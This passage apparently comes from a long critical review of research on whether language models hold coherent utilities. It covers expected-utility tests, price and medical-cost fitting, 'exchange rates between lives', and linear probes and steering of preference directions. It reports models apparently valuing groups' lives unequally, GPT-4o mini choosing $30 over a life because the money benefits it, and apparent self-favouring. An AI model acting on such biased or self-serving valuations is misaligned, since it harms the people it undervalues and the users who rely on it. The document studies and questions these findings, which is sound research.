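Mazeika and colleagues didn't test independence directly either. The usual test offers two choices. The first is between a sure kayak and an 80% chance of a horse. The second divides both probabilities by four, leaving a 25% chance of a kayak or a 20% chance of a horse. Independence implies that anyone who takes the sure kayak should also take the 25% chance of one. Economists call switching from the sure kayak to the 20% chance of a horse the common ratio effect. The effect seems to be widespread among people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a review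 in which 78% of 143 studies of expected utility theory found evidence consistent with the effect.

The same paper warns that random choice can produce the effect even in an expected utility maximiser. Quartering the probabilities also quarters the utility gap between the options, so the second choice is closer to chance. Suppose the sure kayak's utility is 1 higher than the alternative's, and each option has a σ of 1 in both choices. The chooser takes the kayak 76% of the time in the first choice and 57% in the second. It therefore shows the common ratio effect in 33% of trials and the opposite switch in 14%, which looks like a systematic violation of expected utility theory.

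Counting switches would therefore make a noisy language model look less rational than it is. Comparing majorities would be safer. Under the same assumptions about noise, an expected utility maximiser that takes the sure kayak more than half the time will also take the 25% chance of a kayak more than half the time, so a reversed majority would be evidence against expected utility. Researchers could run this test easily, since they can ask a model each question hundreds of times.

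In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models chose among portfolios and largely met the paper's measures of completeness, transitivity and continuity, but did worst on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that adding a third option doesn't change how a chooser compares the first two. Despite the similar name, it differs from the independence condition in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which concerns mixing lotteries, so a model that breaks the first hasn't been shown to break the second.

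### Whether models value states as means

Expected utility is also relevant to whether a chooser values something for what it leads to. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted with a higher salary or burnt out and leaving the company. His chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't.

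If a starting state matters only as a means, its value is the average of the final states' values, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose promotion is worth 1 and burnout −1. Working hard is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, and not working for the promotion is worth −0.6. The gap between the starting states' values should be half the gap between the final states' values. For each scenario, Mazeika and colleagues found the final-state values that best fitted the model's utilities under this rule and measured the remaining error. Models with higher MMLU scores tended to have lower error (correlation −55.6%).

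As a control, they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, for example by making hard work lower the chance of promotion. The error no longer fell as capability rose (the correlation was 13.4%), and they describe the error as much higher than with realistic probabilities. They take this as further evidence that models value some outcomes as means to an end.

The control shows that the good fit depends on realistic probabilities, but the paper doesn't specify whether the models saw the control's unrealistic ones, and the interpretation depends on this. If the questions described only the states, the control compared the same utilities with unrealistic probabilities, and we would expect a poor fit. If the questions stated the unrealistic probabilities, the result counts against means–end reasoning, because a model that values hard work only for the promotion should value it less on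 learning that it usually leads to burnout.

The models may simply have learned which states usually lead to good ones. People write approvingly of hard work partly because it often pays off, and a model that reproduces this approval will rate hard work between burnout and promotion without working out its consequences. Such ratings could still guide behaviour, as a person's habits do, but they wouldn't adapt to new circumstances.

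A better test would use states that have no reputation for being good or bad. For example, Bob could go through a green door or a blue door, each with a stated probability of leading to a promotion. If the utilities of the doors changed whenever the probabilities did, the model would have to be using the probabilities, because it would have little writing about the merits of either door to draw on.

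### Prices as a scale

Another way to test magnitudes is to measure them in money instead of in units of noise. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models written descriptions of a person's preferences and asked how much that person would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked the models to compare two offers with listed prices and state how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them.

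The answers to these questions should agree. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $400 for a flight listed at $300 and up to $460 for another listed at $340. The person would gain $100 from the first flight and $120 from the second, so the second could cost $20 more before the person became indifferent between them. If the model instead answers that the second flight must be $10 cheaper for the person to be indifferent, the results of the two methods differ by $30 and favor different flights.

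Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and found the set of dollar values that best fitted the average answers for each of nine combinations of product type and preference description. For five models, the best-fitting values missed the answers by more than sampling error in all nine combinations. For Qwen 3.6 27B, they did so in four. The typical error, averaged over descriptions, was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. In 1 to 6 of 48 comparisons per model, the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

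These results are evidence against a precise dollar scale, but a scale that is off by 5% on a flight is still a useful approximation. The hotel results are much worse, but that test used only three rooms at three prices each, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The analysis assumes that a dollar is worth the same at every price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. What people say they would pay also varies with the wording, and Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison.

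More importantly, the models were estimating a described person's preferences, and they could do that inconsistently while having consistent preferences of their own. The study therefore doesn't refute the 2025 utilities. It does show that when models express the strength of a preference as a number, the number can depend on the question format even if the order of the preferences mostly doesn't. A similar experiment could test whether the same is true when models answer for themselves.

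### The costs implied by medical decisions

Yamin, Tang and colleagues studied decisions with uncertain outcomes in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). They gave four models patient information and asked them to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer the decision. The conditions were structural heart disease, diabetes, and causes of fever and crying in children. Because choices depend on beliefs as well as values, they separately asked them for the probability that the patient had the condition.

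They then looked for the penalties that best explained each model's decisions. Suppose a false alarm has a penalty of 1, a missed illness 4 and deferring 0.5. If the probability of illness is 20%, diagnosing it has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and ruling it out has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so deferring is best. At 60%, the expected penalty for diagnosing falls to 0.4, so diagnosing is best. They could therefore estimate the relative penalties from the probabilities at which a model switched between options.

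Yamin and colleagues compared these fitted costs with the costs the models reported when asked. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probability estimates, implied the model's actual decision. For the last column, the researchers included the model's earlier estimate in the question and refitted the costs.

| Model | Costs the model reported in general | Costs the model reported for a specific case | Costs fitted to its decisions | Costs refitted after showing it its own estimate |
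|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Fitted costs describe the decisions better than the models' own reports do, although for Llama they beat case-specific reports by less than one percentage point. The comparison favours the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match these decisions. Some of the agreement also doesn't require the models to balance risks finely, because in some settings they almost always deferred, and a very low cost of deferring explains that.

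The effect of showing a model its own probability estimate is harder to reconcile with expected utility theory. An expected utility maximiser already uses its estimate, so repeating the number should change nothing. Instead, the models deferred less, and the fitted penalty for deferring rose. One explanation is that the models didn't fully use their estimates until they were shown them, in which case the original fitted utilities reflected that failure as well as the models' values. Seeing the number may also have led the models to treat the question as a calculation and decide in a different way.

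Giving the models the correct probabilities caused a similar problem. If this changed only their beliefs, the costs fitted earlier should have predicted how much their decisions would improve. The correlation between predicted and actual improvements was −0.26. Refitting the costs to the new decisions raised it to 0.75, but that fit used the same decisions it was supposed to explain.

Under each prompt, a few costs described most of the models' decisions, but those costs changed with information that should have affected only beliefs. This fits the summary reading better than the view that one fixed set of costs lies behind every decision. A defender of internal values could reply that a model has stable values but applies them badly until someone states the probabilities. If so, the costs should become stable once every question includes a probability, and should then stay the same when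 the wording changes.

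## What exchange rates between lives measure

The best-known result of the 2025 study is also about relative value. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Their chart ranks lives in 11 countries from most to least valued: Nigeria, Pakistan, India, Brazil, China, Japan, Italy, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another chart, which compares people with different religious views, ranks Muslim lives highest and Christian lives lowest, with about ten Christian lives valued the same as one atheist life.

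The researchers calculated these ratios from utilities fitted to GPT-4o's preferences. GPT-4o didn't state the ratios itself, and no question mentioned a trade. The calculation can turn a slight preference into a very large ratio.

### From choices to a ratio

Each outcome in these experiments is a quantity of something, such as 500 people from one country being saved from a terminal illness. The researchers vary the number and the group, ask the usual forced-choice questions and fit a utility to each outcome. For each group X, they then draw a curve through the utilities for different numbers of people, N:

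U_X(N) = a_X ln N + b_X

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Since ln 1 = 0, b is the utility of saving one person. The slope a measures how steeply utility rises with the logarithm of the number of people saved. Saving ten times as many people adds about 2.3a to the utility, whether the number rises from 1 to 10 or from 100 to 1,000.

The exchange rate is the ratio of quantities at which two curves are level. To find how many American lives equal one Japanese life, we set a_US ln N + b_US equal to b_Japan and solve for N:

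N = e^((b_Japan − b_US) / a_US)

The exchange rate is the same at every quantity if the two slopes are equal, and otherwise it varies with the quantity. Suppose b_Japan is 0.46 higher than b_US, and the slopes are 0.2 for Americans and 0.3 for Japanese. One Japanese life has the same utility as 10 American lives, but 100 Japanese lives have the same utility as about 10,000. Starting from one American life instead gives a rate of 4.6 American lives per Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues combine "forward and backward comparisons" so that the rate from Japan to the US is the reciprocal of the rate from the US to Japan, but they don't give the formula. A geometric mean would do this, turning 10 and 4.6 into 6.8.

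The arbitrary zero and unit of fitted utilities don't affect the ratio, because the zero cancels out of the difference between the b's and the unit cancels when we divide by the slope. In principle, we could find a rate without meaningful utility magnitudes by increasing the number of Americans until the model switched its choice. The magnitudes matter here because the researchers locate the switch by fitting a curve.

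The researchers first estimated each outcome's utility separately, then fit the logarithmic curve to those estimates. A critic who reran the released code found that the first step sometimes ranked outcomes in an obviously wrong order, such as receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000. He suggested building the curve into the first step. The researchers replied that estimating utilities separately let them check whether a logarithmic curve fits, and that some misordering is normal with noisy data.

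They also exclude any group whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05. This still allows a typical error of 0.22. With a slope of 0.2, an error of that size at one point corresponds to a threefold difference in the number of people. The whole curve should be more accurate than that, because errors at several points partly cancel out.

The rule also fails to exclude the most troublesome case, a model that ignores the numbers completely. Every quantity would then have about the same utility, so a flat line would fit almost perfectly and the group would pass, but its exchange rates would be meaningless. For example, with a slope of 0.01 and the same difference of 0.46 between the b's, one Japanese life would equal about 10²⁰ American lives.

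### How a slight preference becomes ten to one

Suppose both countries' curves have a slope of 0.2 and every σ is 1. An exchange rate of 10 to 1 then requires a utility difference of only 0.46, and the model picks the Japanese about 63% of the time when choosing between equal numbers of people from the two countries. With a slope of 0.5, the same rate requires a difference of 1.15, and the model picks the Japanese 79% of the time. The exchange rate is the same in both cases, but the model's preference is much more consistent in the second.

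A rate of 10 to 1 means that changing the country has the same effect on utility as multiplying the number of people by ten. The ratio therefore depends as much on the model's sensitivity to numbers as on its preference between countries. The table holds the preference fixed at 63% and changes only the slope:

| Slope | How often the fit predicts a choice of 100 people over 10 from the same country | American lives per Japanese life |
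|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 100 |
| 0.2 | 63% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 79% | 2.5 |
| 1.0 | 95% | 1.6 |

The model has the same national bias in every row. The bias looks extreme in the top row because the number of people saved hardly affects the model's choices there. The model is close to indifferent between saving ten people and saving a hundred, which is more striking than the bias, but a reader who hears "100 to 1" will probably imagine a strong prejudice.

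Shallow slopes also magnify errors. With a slope of 0.2, an error of 0.1 in the utility difference can move a rate of 10 to anywhere between 6 and 16. With a slope of 0.5, the range is 8 to 12. The rate would also be difficult to check directly. With a slope of 0.2 and a rate of 10, the model should pick one Japanese life over 5 American lives 54% of the time, and over 20 American lives 46% of the time. Distinguishing 54% from an even split would take about 600 answers, and the 2025 study normally collected 20 per pair.

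These slopes are illustrations. Mazeika and colleagues published the curves for an experiment on wellbeing but not the slopes for countries, so we can't convert the 10-to-1 rate into a choice share. The rate would reflect a serious bias if the slope were steep. Publishing each rate with its slope and the choice share at equal numbers would show whether it does.

A shallow slope might reflect real insensitivity to numbers, which people also show when they judge large tragedies. But I expect almost any capable model would choose 100 people over 10 from the same country nearly every time if asked directly, and the critic who reran the code reported that models get such obvious comparisons right. If so, the slope mostly reflects comparisons between countries, where everything else the two descriptions suggest may also affect the choice. It doesn't measure whether the model understands that more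 lives are better. As with $10, $11 and a kayak, the Thurstonian model cannot fit both the comparisons within a country and those between countries.

The wellbeing experiment compares specific individuals in quality-adjusted life years, a unit in which one year in full health counts as one. The published curves cover amounts from 0.1 to 10 years, and the largest amount in the questions is 100 times the smallest. The chart of exchange rates, however, has a scale from 0.00001 to 1,000. Any rate beyond 100 to 1 comes from extending the curves past the data, because no question included the two amounts to which the fit assigns equal utility.

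### What the headline suggests

An early critic of the preprint objected that the claim about ten American lives suggests decisions that GPT-4o was never shown to make. He said a reader might expect GPT-4o to advise a military commander to sacrifice almost ten Americans to save one Japanese person, to multiply the value of Japanese lives by ten when comparing charities, or, if it ran a company, to accept ten times as many workplace deaths among American employees as among Japanese ones. Researchers could test each of these in a simulation by changing only the nationalities, but the 2025 study fitted curves to the model's answers about which state of the world it would prefer.

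The researchers replied that the curves fit very well, that they had tried several phrasings with similar results, and that forced choices are standard in behavioural economics. They also argued that preferences over hypothetical states matter even if the model never acts on them. If a person says they hate people from some country, most of us would find that worrying even if they had never hurt anyone.

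This is a good reason to study the answers, but the comparison assumes that the model has expressed something like hatred. A person who picks one group 63% of the time in a forced choice, and picks the larger group only 63% of the time when it is ten times the size of the other, has expressed something much weaker and odder. The quality of the curves doesn't resolve the objection either, because a curve can fit the questionnaire answers perfectly and still be little help in predicting what the model would advise a commander.

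Mazeika and colleagues also note that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people if asked outright. They take this as a sign that the exchange rates reveal values that don't show in the model's ordinary answers. The two kinds of question may instead produce different answers, neither of which is the real one. Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o always chose "No preference" when that was an option, fits either explanation.

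### Saying what happens to the other group

The 2025 question compares two pieces of news and does not state that the people in the rejected option die, so the answers may also reflect what each piece of news implies about the rest of the world.

Suppose someone learns that a person in Nigeria has been cured of malaria. Malaria is common there, so the main surprise is the cure, and the news is good. If the person is in the United States, where malaria is rare, the main surprise is that they had it, which might suggest an outbreak. Someone who values the two lives equally could therefore still prefer the Nigerian news.

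The researchers replied that terminal illness occurs everywhere, so this example doesn't apply to their questions. They had also tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", partly to rule out differences in healthcare, and the magnitudes hardly changed. However, they agreed that they had not designed the options to be mutually exclusive and should have been clearer about this. In the NeurIPS version, they list the unstated baseline as a limitation.

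The critic who raised the point tested it by rewriting the options so that each one gave the fate of both groups. In the original wording, one option might be that 600 Christians are saved from terminal illness and the other that 500 Muslims are. In the new wording, the first option is that the 600 Christians are saved and the 500 Muslims die, and the second is the reverse. He ran the full experiment on GPT-4o with both wordings:

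| Exchange rate for GPT-4o | 2025 study | Rerun, original wording | Rerun, both fates stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| American lives per Japanese life | About 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives per Nigerian life | More than 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Christian lives per atheist life | About 10 | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives per Muslim life | More than 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

All four rates moved towards 1, and the two largest fell by about three-quarters. A chooser who attached a fixed value to each life should have kept the same ratios, because stating both fates doesn't change how many lives are at stake. But each rate stayed on the same side of 1 as before. The critic doubted that a rate of 1.4 could be distinguished from equality, given the noise, and he published results for only a few of the groups. The agreement in direction suggests, but doesn't prove, that the whole ranking survived.

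The original wording also gave an exchange rate of about 6 in the rerun, compared with 10 in the study. With a slope of 0.2, this difference would mean the model picked the Japanese 60% of the time instead of 63%, so it need not mean the replication failed. The rerun also used the model's answer probabilities instead of sampled answers.

The drop from 6.2 to 1.7 has two possible explanations, and we can't tell from the ratios alone which is right. If the slope stayed at 0.2, the model's preference for the Japanese at equal numbers fell from 60% to 53%, so the bias nearly vanished. Or the bias may have stayed at 60% while the slope rose from 0.2 to about 0.7. The second explanation is plausible because an option that mentions 600 people living and 500 dying draws more attention to the numbers. In that case, the rewording would have made GPT-4o more sensitive to the number of lives without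 reducing its bias between countries.

A smaller example in the same exchange is less reliable. GPT-4o mini chose $30 over saving a Muslim person's life with 68% probability when the money was option B, and explained that the money would benefit it directly. When the money was option A, it almost always saved the life. When the options stated that the person would die if it took the money, it saved the life more than 99.9% of the time in both orders. The researchers couldn't reproduce the choice of $30, and the critic then found that the probabilities varied between identical requests. Sums of money also ranked near the bottom of the full rankings, so this example doesn't undermine the rates between groups of people.

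### Who "you" refers to

Mazeika and colleagues also concluded from the exchange rates that GPT-4o is selfish, because it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The chart labels the bar as GPT-4o's valuation of itself, but the curve it is based on is labelled "You".

The critic tested three descriptions of the recipient on GPT-4o mini. Extra years of healthy life were worth most when they went to "you", much less when the text added that "you" meant an AI assistant based on GPT-4, and less still when they went to such an assistant without the word "you". If GPT-4o behaves the same way, much of its apparent selfishness comes from the word "you", which in most human writing refers to a person. He tested a smaller model on a subset of the individuals, so his results do not yet refute the original finding, but they are a reason to rerun the experiment with the recipient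 explicitly described as an AI.

### Newer models and loaded names

In October 2025, a blogger applied a similar method to newer models and to groups defined by race, sex and immigration status. Large ratios were still common. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, saving a white person was worth an eighth as much as saving a black person and an eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. In GPT-5, white lives were worth about a twentieth as much as those of other racial groups, which were valued almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 had similar ratios. Women were worth more than men in every model. The difference was modest in Claude Haiku 4.5, where a man was worth about two-thirds of a woman, but in GPT-5 Mini one woman was worth 4.35 men.

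Grok 4 Fast was the only model that was roughly even-handed on race and sex. The blogger suspected that its developer, xAI, had done this on purpose. Whatever the reason, its result shows that the method doesn't produce large ratios for every model.

Models differed more on immigration. DeepSeek V3.1 valued native-born Americans above every immigrant group, while GPT-5 valued most immigrants at two to three times as much as native-born Americans. The most extreme rate came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which valued undocumented immigrants at about 7,000 times as much as US immigration enforcement (ICE) agents. With a slope of 0.2, that rate implies that Haiku would choose the immigrants over an equal number of agents about 89% of the time. This would be a strong preference, but much weaker than most people would take 7,000 to 1 to mean.

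The list also included "illegal aliens", which refers to much the same people as "undocumented immigrants". Haiku ranked undocumented immigrants first and illegal aliens second from last. The published comparisons imply that it valued a person described by the first phrase between 40 and 70 times as much as one described by the second. No view about whose lives matter could justify this gap, but we would expect it if the model responds to how favourably each phrase describes people, since writers who say "illegal alien" are usually less sympathetic than those who say "undocumented immigrant".

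The same explanation could apply to other groups, because texts about Nigerians, white people or Christians also have typical tones and topics. It fits the summary reading well, because the utilities would summarise many learned associations with the words. A defender of internal values could say that the model cares about whatever it associates with the phrase. That would mean the model values descriptions, so "exchange rate between lives" would be the wrong name for the result.

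To separate the effect of the group from the effect of the wording, researchers could describe each group in several ways, some flattering and some not, and check whether the exchange rates vary more between groups than between descriptions of the same group.

### The direction and the ratio

There is reasonably good evidence of bias in a particular direction, since pure noise wouldn't keep favouring the same side. In GPT-4o, the few published comparisons favoured the same side after a substantial rewording. The ranking of countries also looked similar on Khan and colleagues' four-point scale. In 2026, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, whose main experiment concerns behaviour, again found unequal valuations by nationality and religion.

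The direction disappeared in GPT-4o when the scale included "No preference", and in Haiku's answers, renaming a group could move it from one end of a ranking to the other. The evidence therefore supports only the fairly narrow claim that when GPT-4o must choose between these groups under these names, it tends to favour some of them, with Americans and Christians near the bottom.

The ratio is unstable. One clearer wording cut it from 6.2 to 1.7 in the same model, and even the original wording produced both 6 and 10. During the discussion of the preprint, the researchers said that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1. They said they planned to add this result to the paper, but the NeurIPS version doesn't include it. They compared the rates without and with reasoning to a person's quick and considered judgments, and accepted that a model doesn't have a single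 utility function for all settings.

On that account, "ten American lives for one Japanese life" describes GPT-4o's quick answers to one form of question, and a different ratio could be just as accurate for another form. Someone worried about a model that allocates medical care would learn more by testing it on realistic patient files that differ only in nationality, with as much time to reason as it would have in use, than by relying on this ratio.

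## Whether linear probes find the utilities inside the model

Rewording a question can change an exchange rate, but we can't tell from the answers alone whether anything inside the model changed too. Researchers who have the model's weights can look for utilities more directly, in its activations. They usually use a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations, trained here to predict the fitted utility.

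### How a linear probe works

Building a probe for utilities takes five steps:

1. Researchers collect a model's choices and fit a utility to each outcome.
2. They give the model one outcome, such as "You receive a kayak", with nothing to compare it to.
3. They record the activations at one layer and one position, often the last token, because by then the model has processed the whole text.
4. They search for weights, one per activation, that bring the weighted sum close to the fitted utilities.
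5. They fix the weights and test them on choices or outcomes that they left out of step 4.

If h(o) is the list of activations for outcome o, w the list of weights and b a constant, the predicted utility is

û(o) = w · h(o) + b

Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values of 2, −1 and 0.5 for the kayak. With weights of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.4 and b = 0, the predicted utility would be 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1. Real layers are much larger, with 5,376 activations at each token in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google.

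We can think of the activations as the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, and the probe's score depends on how far along that direction the point lies. In one form of steering, researchers add a multiple of this direction to the activations, which moves the point towards higher or lower scores.

Researchers keep the probe simple because a more complex one could learn on its own that curing a disease is better than getting a mug, and its success would reveal little about the model. A weighted sum mostly has to rely on distinctions the model has already computed. It can still memorise the utilities, though. With 5,376 weights and 500 outcomes, some set of weights will nearly always match every utility exactly, even if the utilities are random. Researchers usually limit this with ridge regression, which penalises large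 weights, but the main safeguard is to test the probe on outcomes that weren't used to fit it.

### The 2025 result

Mazeika and colleagues trained two linear probes on each layer's activations, one to predict the centre of the bell curve for an outcome's utility and one to predict its width. They trained the probes on the same choices as the direct Thurstonian fit, then checked how many held-out choices the probes' utilities predicted. Accuracy rose with depth, and accuracy at the best layer rose with model scale, approaching that of the direct fit. They concluded that larger models contain internal representations of utility.

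Ren and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small gap in a follow-up study. They showed each model pairs of conversations, formatted as though it had taken part in them, and asked which had made it happier. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that probes on 12 open models predicted 82.9% of these choices, compared with 84.6% for the direct fit.

These results count against the strongest version of the artifact reading, which holds that the ranking arises only when the model compares two options. The 2025 probes used activations for a single outcome, so no second option, answer letter or position could have influenced the score.

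The trends with depth and scale are weaker evidence than they seem. Early layers mostly carry information about individual words, and later layers combine it. Anything that depends on the whole sentence, such as whether it describes a gift or a chore, should therefore be easier to predict from later layers.

Larger models also have more activations per layer, which gives training more directions to choose from, and more layers from which to pick the best result. Larger models make less noisy choices too, but this also improves the direct fit, so it can't explain why the gap closes. A useful control would be to train the same kind of probe on something unrelated to preference, such as whether an outcome takes place in the United States. If those probes improved with scale at the same rate, the trend would show that larger models represent sentences better in general, which would be compatible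 with internal values but wouldn't be special evidence for them.

The direct fit has no utility for an outcome missing from its training choices, so the two methods can only be compared on outcomes that the direct fit already covers. If the probes learned from the same choices, they may have done well partly by memorising utilities. Memorisation probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Even small models have more activations per layer than there are outcomes on the list, so memorisation should have worked almost as well for them.

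### What else a probe can pick up

Even a probe that predicts the utilities of new outcomes well may be detecting something other than value. Suppose that half of the variation in utilities is between topics, such as disasters, gifts and chores. A probe that detected only the topic couldn't distinguish a good gift from a bad one, but its outputs would have a correlation of 0.71 with the utilities. If the outputs and utilities both follow bell curves, the probe would also put 75% of random pairs of outcomes in the right order.

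A linear probe could also detect how pleasant people find an outcome. In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) studied text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that converts text into a list of 1,536 numbers. They used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums. For each pair, they subtracted one scenario's numbers from the other's, then found the single direction along which these differences varied most. They used the human rankings only to decide which end of that direction meant "more pleasant".

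This one direction ranked 73.7% of test pairs correctly, almost as many as BERT-large, an older language model trained on the human rankings (74.6%). The design helped, because the two scenarios in a pair may differ in little except pleasantness, and some of the prompts mentioned pleasantness. When Freire and colleagues processed each scenario separately, the best result was 68.4%. The embedding model had learned enough about human writing to represent what people like, but it makes no choices and plays no character, so it would be odd to call the direction its values.

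*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that a probe could perfectly separate prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure, starting at the first or second layer. A model can't have done much evaluating by then, so the probe may have picked up only the words. The study therefore compares the probe with a program given only word counts.

Probe results can also depend heavily on how researchers test them. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) first reported that a linear probe on a small open model predicted which of two replies people preferred with 84.5% accuracy. A second measurement on the same model and data, with better controls, gave about 61%. The paper had also claimed that the model represents preference as a comparison between two replies, not as a property of each. The later version withdraws this claim because a linear probe cannot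 settle the question. Applying the probe's weights to the difference between two sets of activations gives the same result as scoring each reply separately and subtracting.

Fitting, probing and steering together establish little about values, as a study of stereotypes shows. In *SCoUT* (AAAI 2026), Wu, Li and Xue studied stereotypes of 98 social groups, including doctors, criminals and housekeepers. They asked language models which of two groups was warmer or more competent and fitted a Thurstonian model to the answers. For large language models, the fitted model predicted held-out answers with about 95% accuracy. They then trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of 0.83 with the fitted scores for warmth and 0.90 with those for competence.

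Wu and colleagues also steered the model with these probes while it wrote reviews of professors. A separate program scored how much the reviews emphasised warm, communal qualities. The average score was 57.5 without steering, 40.4 when steered in one direction and 86.7 when steered in the other.

The fit was good, the probes could predict the scores, and steering changed the model's output. These results don't show that the model has preferences about social groups, because the scores describe how it portrays them. A model can rate CEOs as competent and cold without having any preference about what happens to them, just as a sociologist can describe a stereotype accurately without endorsing it.

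### Predicting preferences on new topics

Three harder tests would better show whether a direction represents what the model prefers. The probe should predict preferences on topics it hasn't seen. When the model's preferences change, the probe's score for the same option should change to match. And changing the activations along the probe's direction should change what the model chooses. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin ran all three tests on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, an open model from Alibaba.

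Gilg and colleagues had the model choose between tasks it could do. They took 6,000 prompts from real chats, lists of instructions, mathematics competitions and collections of harmful or ethically difficult requests. The model saw two tasks at a time, picked one and did it, so its choice had a small consequence, unlike a choice between states of the world such as a kayak and lower global poverty. The researchers fitted a utility to each task, trained ridge probes on 5,000 tasks and tested them on the other 1,000, whose utilities came from a separate round of choices.

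On Gemma, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.867. The tasks were then sorted into 14 topics, and a probe was repeatedly trained on 13 of them and tested on the remaining one. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.834. On Qwen, it fell from 0.943 to 0.872. A probe that recognised only the training topics should have done much worse on a new one.

A probe might still rely on general features of the text, such as how difficult or harmful a task looks. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a text encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which represents what a text is about but doesn't choose between tasks. The probes on both language models outperformed this baseline, and by a wider margin on new topics.

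Gilg's earlier write-up of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, describes probes trained to predict the finished Gemma model's preferences from the activations of the base model, which had no post-training. On new topics, the correlation was 0.63, compared with 0.82 for the finished model and 0.35 for a small text encoder. Much of the information was therefore available before developers trained the Assistant. This is roughly consistent with the summary reading, in which the ranking comes from pretraining. The gap between the base and finished models was largest on harmful requests, security, sensitive fiction, mathematics and coding, which post-training tends to emphasise.

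### Tracking preferences when they change

A probe that detects only descriptive features should give a mathematics problem about the same score whether or not the model currently likes mathematics. Gilg and colleagues changed the model's preferences by adding instructions such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". The model's choices and the probe's scores both changed, and the two changes correlated at about 0.95 for tasks about the named subject. In a harder version, they gave the model conflicting instructions. For example, they told it that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, then gave it a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88.

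They also wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt and changed one sentence so that the character was either fascinated or bored by some subject. Of 50 tasks, the one about that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

The most striking test used a character called Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty and despises helpful work. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests, paired each with a benign request on the same topic, and supplied a reply that carried the request out. They then read the probe at the end of the reply. The table shows the average score for harmful requests minus the score for benign ones:

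| Source of the score | Default Assistant | Evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When Gemma played the evil character, the gap reversed, with harmful requests scoring higher than benign ones. The encoder processed the same text, including the character description, and still scored benign requests higher. But its gap narrowed by about 40% as much as Gemma's, so general information about the text explains some of the change in Gemma's scores.

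The reversal was also limited to Gemma, and to the end of the model's own reply. The gap shrank towards zero without changing sign at the end of the user's message on Gemma and at both positions on Qwen. The encoder, which Gilg and colleagues trained to predict the same utilities, is not purely descriptive either, because the gap between its scores for true and false statements reversed under an instruction to lie.

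They next tested whether the Assistant's probe could predict a character's entire set of utilities. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that always predicted the Assistant's preferences should also have correlated negatively with them. Instead, the probe's scores had a correlation of 0.243 with the evil character's utilities. This is evidence that the scores depend on the character, but they account for only 6% of the variation in its utilities. In the earlier write-up, which used a slightly different layer and token, the probe's correlation for the same character was −0.16. Because such small differences in method changed the sign, the result is weak evidence on its own.

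The probes gave mixed results on characters created by further training rather than by instructions. For every character-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B tested, the probe predicted the character's utilities better than the Assistant's utilities did. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the Assistant's. Each probe predicted its own character's utilities well, with a correlation of 0.71 or higher. The extra training may have created a partly separate set of preferences. If so, a probe can fail without warning after a developer updates a model.

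### Changing the choice

Gilg and colleagues tested whether the model's choices depend on the probe's direction by adding that direction to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracting it at the words describing the other. On Gemma, changes of at most 6% of the activations' typical size moved the chance of choosing a given task from about 1% to about 99%. The method worked even when one task was harmful and the other benign. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Changing the activations for only one of the two tasks had roughly half the effect.

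The earlier write-up reported a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where the model was already undecided. It used a direction from layer 31, the best layer for predicting utilities. The later experiments found that steering works between layers 17 and 26 and works best at layer 23, while prediction is best around layer 32. Choosing the layer by predictive accuracy had apparently hidden most of the causal effect.

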